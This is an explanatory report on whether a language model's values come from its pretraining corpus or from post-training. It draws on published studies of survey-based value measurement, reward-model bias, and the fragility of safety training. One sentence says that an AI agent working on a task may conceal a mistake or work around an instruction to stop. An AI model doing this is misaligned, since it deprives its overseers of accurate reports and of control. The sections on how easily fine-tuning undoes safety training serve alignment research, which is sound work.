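# Does Pretraining Data Determine a Language Model's Values or Supply Raw Material for Them?

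## Training stages and what counts as a model's values

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and then train it on far less material to act as an assistant. The resulting assistant usually favours some positions over others on subjects such as immigration and abortion and in moral dilemmas, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the corpus fixes these leanings, so that attitudes common in the text become common in the answers. Others think the corpus contains nearly every attitude that anyone has written down, and later training determines which of them the assistant shows. A developer who wants a model with different values needs to know which account is nearer the truth, because changing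 the corpus means sifting trillions of words, while changing the later training means writing some thousands of example conversations.

### From text prediction to assistant

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares this forecast with the token that did follow and adjusts the model's internal weights so that the forecast would come out slightly better next time. For a text of N tokens the program minimises

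$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for truth or approval. Suppose that 60% of the texts on some policy support it and 40% oppose it. If the model ignores context, its loss is lowest when its predictions match that split, which makes the first account appealing. But the loss falls further if the model learns that a party newsletter and a trade union leaflet continue differently. It therefore learns both attitudes and the settings in which each occurs, which is the starting point for the second account.

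The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their training data, and its Olmo 3 family lets readers see every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, dropped poor pages, repeated the best ones up to seven times and raised the share of science and software. To judge quality, they used a classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text. How often an attitude appears in a modern corpus therefore already reflects developers' choices, even when they made those choices without considering attitudes.

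Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected set, which for Olmo 3 is 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and code. About 6% of the set is instructions with answers and a further 8% is worked reasoning, all of it synthetic. The model then trains briefly on long documents, which completes the base model. A base model can continue almost any text but has no settled role as an assistant. Olmo 3's base model has nevertheless trained on billions of tokens of assistant-like material, and an experiment that treats such a model as purely a product of ordinary human writing must account for this material.

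Everything after this point is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective but applies it to example conversations, where the model learns to produce the response given the prompt. Preference optimisation works on pairs of responses to one prompt, a better and a worse. An older method first trains a reward model on human comparisons and then adjusts the assistant to score well with it, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Olmo 3 uses a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. In its basic form DPO minimises, for each pair,

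$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the better response and y_l the worse one. π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better response over the worse one more strongly than the frozen copy does. Whether this changes the model's values depends on the pairs. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, the better response came from a large model and the worse one from a small model, so the two differed mainly in competence.

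In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Programs grade mathematics, code and precise instructions, while another language model grades general conversation. The amounts for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the 7-billion-weight model that answers directly, are as follows.

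| Stage | Data | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | Next token of ordinary text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Next token of selected text |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Next token of long documents |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 45.4 billion tokens | Imitation of worked answers |
| SFT on direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens (about 2.15 million prompts) | Imitation of short answers |
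| Preference optimisation | about 260,000 pairs | Better response over worse |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | Grader's score |

Pretraining uses about 120 times as many tokens as the two rounds of SFT together. This ratio alone doesn't show that pretraining determines the model's values, because training ends with the later stages, which focus on the situation in which people will use the model.

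### Values as what responses favour

In this report, a model's values are the considerations and positions that its responses and choices consistently favour, whether or not it has inner experience. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research programme, adopts a similar definition from earlier work: "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry".

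Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn the idea into something measurable. They start from the stance of a single response, which can support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic. A model's value on topic T is then its expected distribution over the three stances:

$$V_T(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_T|}\sum_{q \in Q_T}\sum_{a} P_{\text{model}}(a \mid q)\, P(s \mid q, a)$$

Q_T is a set of questions on the topic, and |Q_T| is the number of questions. P_model(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and P(s | q, a) is the probability that this answer takes stance s (support, neutral or oppose). To estimate the quantity, Bhatia and colleagues asked a model 550 questions on 11 topics and collected five answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then assigned each answer a probability for each stance, and the researchers averaged these over answers and questions. Two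 of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and found 92% agreement. A result of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on immigration would mean that GPT-4o assigned "neutral" an average probability of 70%.

A model that firmly supports half the questions on a topic and firmly opposes the other half gets the same average score as a model that answers at random. Only the first holds positions in any useful sense, and telling them apart requires measuring how much each model's answers to the same question vary.

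### Opinions, choices and conduct

The formula covers expressed opinions, but a model's values can also show in its choices and actions. A written scenario can ask it to choose between two actions that favor different values. During a long task with access to files or other software, it may conceal a mistake or work around an instruction to stop, even though nobody has asked it about honesty or obedience. Much of the concern about AI safety is about this last kind of behavior, so it would be useful if expressed opinions predicted it.

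They only partly predict even scenario choices. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented the same 5,144 situations in several formats to 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote free answers. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the study ranked ten basic values by how strongly each format favoured them. The median correlation between the rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its top rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight of its comparisons, and wrote a free answer about legal options and safety. The two correlations involving free answers are less reliable because they depend on software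 that infers values from text, and no configuration met the study's standard for how much of the text that software could score.

The same study shows that models are hard to compare before and after post-training because base models may not answer the questions. Its panel included 15 base models, and 18 of the 35 configurations produced too few usable answers for the researchers to test whether ratings predict choices. All ten configurations that passed the test had gone through instruction training. A base model that fails to answer a question should not be counted as neutral on it. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" to their questions to get base models to answer.

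A model's choice in a written dilemma only describes an act. Claims about deception and about willingness to accept correction each need their own evidence, separate from results about opinions.

### How far to trust the measurements

Most studies of model values borrow questionnaires designed for people. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this practice using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Without an instruction to pick an answer, four of the ten models they tested never picked one, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Earlier studies had mostly forced a choice. When forced to choose, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions after trivial rewording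 ("your view" for "your opinion"), and a Mistral model did so on 14. The overall scores moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

The models' answers changed again when they responded in free text. On roughly one proposition in three, a model that mostly agreed in multiple choice mostly disagreed in writing, and no proposition shifted the other way. This one-way shift looks more like a general habit of disagreeing in essays than a change of politics. Both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quadrant under every rewording of the multiple-choice question. The direction of a political lean can therefore stay the same while its size changes, which fits the advice of Röttger and colleagues to make local claims, tied to a setting, instead of global ones.

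Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the layout of the answers also affects which ones models choose. When they reversed the order of the options on 180 opinion questions, or asked for a number instead of the full text, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. They also revisited a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o ranked the countries when a four-point scale forced a preference, but chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale had a neutral midpoint. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to the format. That seems right as a warning against the original claim, but the uniform neutrality is also a product of format, and may reflect a trained answer to a sensitive question.

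Forcing a model to choose can either lower or raise the measured agreement between the values it endorses and the choices it makes. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they ranked them through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal" or "depends", the correlation between the two rankings rose, for one large Llama model from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out. When the dilemmas also allowed those answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few non-neutral choices remained to rank the values. A reported gap between what a model endorses and what it chooses may thus largely reflect which answers the test allowed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction of the forced-choice effect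 as disputed. It also reports that consistency on questionnaire items declines on everyday queries, which suggests that the wording of such items cues a socially desirable answer.

Newer models still have this problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Answers often shifted substantially depending on whether the prompt described the user's country, assigned the model a nationality or asked for a forecast of what people there would say. Some remedies are easy to apply, though. Chetvergov and colleagues found that option order affected choices in all 18 configurations where they could test it, but ten favoured the first position and eight the second, and the median bias was about two percentage points. Presenting every pair in both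 orders shows which choices stay the same. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends sampling dozens of answers per question, after finding that using only the most probable answer can give a different result.

Refusals cause a subtler error in measuring a model's values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses a test of 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the top-scoring response is consistently a refusal to help. A model that refuses often will therefore appear to hold a set of protective values. Across 12 leading models, many value rankings correlated strongly with this refusal component, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The correlation was weaker in a revised test without refusals, but it persisted because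 safety-related values tend to vary together anyway.

Two of these errors make post-training look more important than it is. Random noise in the answers hides any relation between the corpus and the finished model, so the corpus seems to matter less than it does. Refusal training, a normal part of SFT, can look like a broad change of values when the model has learned only one habit. A shared quirk, such as a preference for the first option, has the opposite effect because it makes two models look more alike than they are.

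### The rival predictions

The two accounts predict different results for an experiment in which researchers vary how often an attitude appears in the corpus, train a model on each version, and give every model the same post-training. If the corpus determines values, the finished models' probabilities of expressing the attitude should still differ in proportion to the change in the corpus. If the corpus is raw material, those probabilities should be much the same.

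The other experiment keeps the base model fixed and varies the post-training. The raw-material account predicts that one base model can acquire very different values with little post-training. If the corpus determines values, such light training should shift them little. For scale, Olmo 3's SFT on direct answers used less than 0.1% as many tokens as its pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and left the role of pretraining to future work.

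The effect of a difference in the pretraining corpus might persist through post-training that doesn't cover the topic but vanish under post-training that does, so a result from the first experiment is hard to interpret without knowing what the post-training data contained. The answer could also differ between a model's opinions and its conduct. A third view is that pretraining supplies a range of characters and post-training picks one, which would make the part of the corpus about how AI systems behave especially relevant.

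## The view that the corpus sets the values

People who hold this view accept that post-training changes a model's manner and teaches it to refuse some requests, but they doubt that a small amount of late training can replace preferences the model built up over trillions of tokens. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in pretraining and midtraining, about 300 times the 37.5 billion in post-training.

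The imbalance is much greater for preference data. Even if every response in Olmo 3 7B Instruct's 260,000 preference pairs were 1,000 tokens long, the pairs would contain about half a billion tokens, or one for every 11,000 tokens of pretraining. Quantity alone doesn't show whether pretraining determines a model's values, but the mathematics of standard post-training gives a reason why later training might leave earlier preferences in place.

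### The penalty for leaving the base model

When developers tune a model with a reward model, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Call the starting model π₀, the model in training π, and the reward for answer y to prompt x r(x, y). For a single prompt, training then maximises

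$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets how much it costs. The best possible π has a simple form, and the proof takes a few lines (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version). Because r equals β log exp(r/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

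The terms π₀ exp(r/β) don't add up to 1 across answers, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), makes them one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With this substitution the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The ideal tuned model is the starting model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised.

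Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, regardless of the starting model. The case for the corpus therefore depends on the penalty, or on something else that keeps the trained model close to the starting one.

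Taking the ratio of two answers a and b removes Z(x) and shows what the starting model contributes:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

The reward adds to the base model's log-odds. Suppose base model A gives an attitude a probability of 80%, base model B gives it 20%, and the same reward favours it by 2 nats (the last term equals 2). Each model's odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so A goes from 4:1 to about 30:1 and B from 1:4 to about 1.8:1.

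| Reward advantage | Model A | Model B | Visible gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 2.77 |
| 2 nats | 97% | 65% | 32 points | 2.77 |
| 5 nats | 99.8% | 97.4% | 2 points | 2.77 |

Post-training leaves the difference between the two models unchanged in log-odds, although the difference in their answers shrinks by half in the second row and almost disappears in the third. This supports the corpus view, but only up to a point, because users see the answers and not the log-odds. At 5 nats, users would find it hard to tell the two models apart in ordinary use.

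The first row may matter more in practice. When the reward doesn't distinguish between two answers, training leaves the starting model's odds between them unchanged. If human raters split evenly on a moral question and the reward model reflects this, model A still takes one side 80% of the time and model B takes the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this carry-over as a flaw of the method and proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model's preferences match people's.

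### How far real training follows the formula

The π₀ in the formula is rarely the base model. In the OLMo 2 training sequence described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), preference optimisation starts from a model that has undergone SFT on 861,812 examples, and reinforcement learning starts from the preference-optimised model. The corpus therefore affects π₀ only through SFT, which has no KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT can move a model arbitrarily far from where it started. This is the weakest step in the derivation, and anyone who uses the derivation to argue that the corpus sets the values has to show separately that SFT preserves the base model's preferences.

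The penalty can also be very weak. The same OLMo 2 settings use a β of 0.01 for reinforcement learning, so at the optimum one unit of normalised reward would be worth 100 nats, enough to overwhelm any difference between base models. But these rewards are for mathematics and following precise instructions. They don't score attitudes directly, so on attitudes the formula is closer to the first row of the table. Preference optimisation in Olmo 3 uses a β of 5, but Ettinger and colleagues divide each response's log-ratio by its length. For a 500-token response, this amounts to a β of 0.01 in the basic DPO loss.

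Training also usually stops short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. This still gives the corpus view some support, since early stopping also keeps a model near its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues provide stronger support. They report that when a model learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, training tends towards the solution closest to the original model in KL divergence, even when many solutions perform equally well. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise traces the effect to training on the model's own samples. Training can rarely reinforce an answer that the model almost never produces.

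### Reward models inherit values too

The worked example gave both models the same reward. In practice the reward comes from a reward model, which developers usually build by training a language model to output a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original language model's preferences carry over into the score.

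The researchers took ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model can score any answer, so they could ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and rank lists of words by score. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the worst thing instead of the greatest. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated for two broad dimensions of value, agency and communion. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

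The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. This reversal matters because a model that merely gave familiar words high scores would have favoured the same words in both cases. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama models therefore favoured agency only in comparison with the Gemma models.

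In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found an example of this in two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. In questions about the greatest thing, Llama models favoured words for authority and fairness, while Gemma models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. When the questions asked about the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a tendency to use certain words than a difference in values.

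#### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences from the language models they are built on, those language models should show them too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns that both models can produce as single tokens. They found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions from before any post-training. The corpus view depends on the second finding, because Google's and Meta's post-training could explain a split that appeared only in the instruction-tuned versions.

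They then ran the KL formula backwards. If tuning multiplies a distribution by exp(r/β), any two models imply a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Raw log-ratios exaggerate differences between tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. As a check, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the weighted score identified those words. For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first out of some 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and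 the gap mostly widened with model size.

#### Whether preference data removes it

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, with identical settings for each base model, on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one collection or 77,000 from another. With the 77,000, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, shrank early, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The gap was smaller in runs with more data, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to close it.

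That number is a problem for the corpus view, because Olmo 3's preference set is more than twice as large. A developer with an ordinary amount of preference data could apparently remove this particular difference. But when the researchers added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B as a third base, its reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap between it and the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons, and it didn't narrow at all in the 77,000-comparison run. Two reward models from other developers also still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though this may be because those developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

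Christian and colleagues conclude that "reward models are not a blank slate," and for one-word answers the evidence is good. They did not train an assistant against these reward models, so the effect on finished assistants is an inference. The KL formula gives an idea of its size. Suppose each base model in the earlier example supplied its own reward model, and these favoured the attitude by 2.5 nats for A and 1.5 nats for B. Model A would reach 98% and model B only 53%. Post-training would then amplify the difference between the base models, increasing the gap in log-odds from 2.77 to 3.77.

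### Swapping the later training

A more direct approach is to give different base models the same later training and compare the results. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained each base model with every pairing of two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and a standard form of reinforcement learning), for eight combinations in all. They then tested the models on small social dilemmas. For example, a speaker thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what the speaker would say. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and making a certain impression.

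As expected, preference data that emphasised harmlessness moved both models towards kindness, and data that emphasised truthfulness moved them towards information. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama in every combination, and the two profiles didn't converge, except that under reinforcement learning all four combinations arrived at a similar value for the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, and they started from versions that Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained. Their result therefore shows that the effects of earlier training persisted, but not which stage produced them.

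In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two open models with no instruction training, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each separately on two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a "90% survival rate" becomes a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining gave 0.104 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

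Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a good deal. Cognitive biases are also not values, though if biases persist, it is more plausible that values do too. The base models hardly showed some of the biases. OLMo scored about zero on three before instruction training and −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a "latent" bias, which instruction training brings out. This is a reasonable reading of the swap, but nobody has observed the latent bias directly.

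### Elasticity

The boldest version of the corpus view holds that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the further post-training has moved a model, the faster it reverts when trained in the opposite direction.

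Their derivation relies on an equivalence between prediction and compression. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a token of probability p, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well, and the average code length is the training loss in other units. Ji and colleagues picture a model as a compressor of three datasets at once: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment, and D₃ for a small amount of later training that disturbs the model. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible continuations and assume that a model of limited size captures only the top levels. In the combined data, each continuation's probability is an average weighted by dataset size:

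$$p^{D}=\frac{|D_1|\,p^{D_1}+|D_2|\,p^{D_2}+|D_3|\,p^{D_3}}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|}$$

Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be normalised compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data. If the probabilities in each tree follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the theorem says that as the disturbance grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

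The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", so compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less. If a model had 120 times as much pretraining data as alignment data (k = 120), a little further training would disturb the alignment 120 times as much as the pretraining, up to the constant factor. Later work has adopted this picture, including *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which attributes the fragility of safety training to this asymmetry.

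The theorem deserves less confidence than the analogy suggests. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as its main limitation. A more serious problem is that the formula treats the three datasets as if the model had trained on them together, whereas real training uses them in sequence and the most recent data usually has the most influence. The definitions also conflict with the interpretation, because the normalised rate is a constant minus the code length, so a rise should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression. The direction of the effect depends on this sign, though the factor of k does not, so evidence for the direction has to come from the experiments.

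#### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points. They collected answers from each saved version, then measured the training loss when earlier versions were trained on later ones' answers and when later versions were trained on earlier ones' answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the margin was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). A later version has already passed through the earlier state, so returning to it may be easier for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

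The rebound experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the initial examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were near their pretrained state. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. The TinyLlama result ties the effect most closely to pretraining. Starting with negative reviews and switching to positive ones gave a similar pattern, as did using DPO for the second step.

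*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) confirmed the rebound and found that it works in both directions. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on benign answers. A pull towards pretraining could explain this too, since both kinds of model return to the same baseline. That explanation fits less well with the paper's findings on safety training. Safety training on narrow data, such as refusals from a fixed template, wore off faster than safety training on varied data, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. The pretraining was the same in each case, so the developer's choice of post-training data also affects how long the effects of that training last.

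The first round of training also continued to affect the models after its visible effect had gone. Huang and colleagues compared models whose scores had fallen back to about the original level. Those that had received more of the first training relearned the behaviour faster. If the models had simply returned to their pretrained state, the length of the first training should have made no difference.

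Elasticity concerns what happens when someone retrains a model. An assistant that nobody retrains stays as post-training left it. The experiments also measured safe answers and the tone of film reviews, not opinions on contested questions. They support the view that post-training is easy to undo, which matters a great deal for openly released models, but they provide little evidence about which values an assistant shows its users before anyone retrains it.

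### A base model is more than its corpus

All this evidence comes from comparing base models, which doesn't isolate the effect of the text they were trained on. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in their corpora, but also in their tokenisers, architectures and training details. Their developers have not published the corpora, so Christian and colleagues could not check whether Llama's contains more writing about freedom or Gemma's more about love. OLMo and T5 have public training data, but their architectures also differ, and Itzhak and colleagues did not look for the text responsible. They say the mechanism is still unclear and list corpus composition, linguistic framing, tokenisation, filtering and sampling among the possible causes.

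Defenders can reply that the other differences are unlikely to explain the preference. A difference in training text could easily lead a model to favour freedom over love, but it is not obvious how a tokeniser or a layer size would. The preference also persists across Llama and Gemma models of very different sizes, which suggests that it comes from something the models in each family share. Training data is the natural candidate.

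 It is still an argument by elimination, and it doesn't identify a single document or topic.

Even if text caused these preferences, it may not have been ordinary human writing. If the base versions of Llama and Gemma trained on synthetic instructions and answers, as Olmo 3's did, some of their preferences could have come from the post-training of the older chatbots that wrote this material.

A firmer answer requires evidence that connects particular text to particular behaviour. Some studies compare models' political answers with the political content of open corpora, and the pretraining runs of Tice and colleagues vary the text about AI while holding the rest of the training fixed. On their own, the results on reward models and swapped training data support the narrower claim that the choice of base model affects the values of models built on it. This is useful to a developer choosing between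 Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but a developer assembling a corpus would still not know which documents to add or remove.

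## The view that post-training sets the values

The opposing view starts from the behavior of base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. A base model will continue a sermon, a party manifesto or a forum argument in the tone and viewpoint of the text, and nothing in the prediction objective makes any of these viewpoints the model's own. People who hold this view think a model acquires positions when a developer trains it to answer in one consistent voice. A few thousand examples can be enough, because the model has already learned how every side argues.

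Base models seem to have no values when researchers survey them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put opinion questions to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All three picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers don't treat this as evidence about the models' values, because the models had never learned the answer format. The case for post-training therefore depends on how much later training can change a model's values.

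### One base model, opposite opinions

Liu, Xu and their co-workers took questions from American opinion surveys on which the most common Democratic answer differs from the most common Republican one. They reworded each training question in 25 ways and built 11 datasets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained the base models on each dataset and counted how many of a model's answers matched each party's:

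$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D+n_R}$$

A score of 1 means that the model always sides with Democrats when it sides with either party, and 0.5 means that it favours neither. After SFT, the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.00 and 0.99 on the topics they had trained on, so the same base model could end up consistently siding with either party, depending on the SFT data.

The models also leaned further in one direction than the datasets they were trained on. On questions outside the training data, the scores moved in the same direction but by less, and they levelled off once one party supplied about 70% of the answers.

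The case for the corpus assumes that SFT preserves the preferences a model already has. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave their 11 partisan models a second round of SFT with new mixtures. Whatever a model's starting position, its score crossed 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic, so the second round had overwritten the first. DPO preserved much more of the starting preference, and a balanced dataset left the models close to where they began. SFT therefore doesn't seem to protect earlier preferences on questions that the data covers. However, these preferences came from a previous round of SFT, and preferences from trillions of tokens of pretraining might be harder to overwrite.

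### What ordinary instruction data does

Developers rarely train an assistant on thousands of partisan survey answers. Bhatia and colleagues tested the effect of data that nobody designed to teach opinions. They trained each of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, separately on two popular datasets. They used about 256,000 examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and about 47,000 from Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. They saved the models at intervals and measured the stances of each saved version with the 550 questions on 11 topics.

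Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. That probability came within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.01 and that of a supportive stance by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on other topics, while those trained on Alpaca were more supportive.

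The datasets themselves differ in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the examples closest to their questions and classified the stance of each. In WildChat 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the neutrality the models learned therefore probably came from GPT-3.5's refusals to comment rather than from a considered middle position. WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca, which could explain why it moved the models further, but not why the two datasets moved them in different directions.

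### Why preference data often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with preference optimisation on two widely used collections of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO, PPO (the older kind of reinforcement learning with a reward model), and SimPO, which drops the frozen reference model and only requires the better response to score higher than the worse one by a fixed margin. The stances from SFT mostly persisted. The researchers call the changes minimal, which is fair for most of them but slightly understates the shift on climate change, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20.

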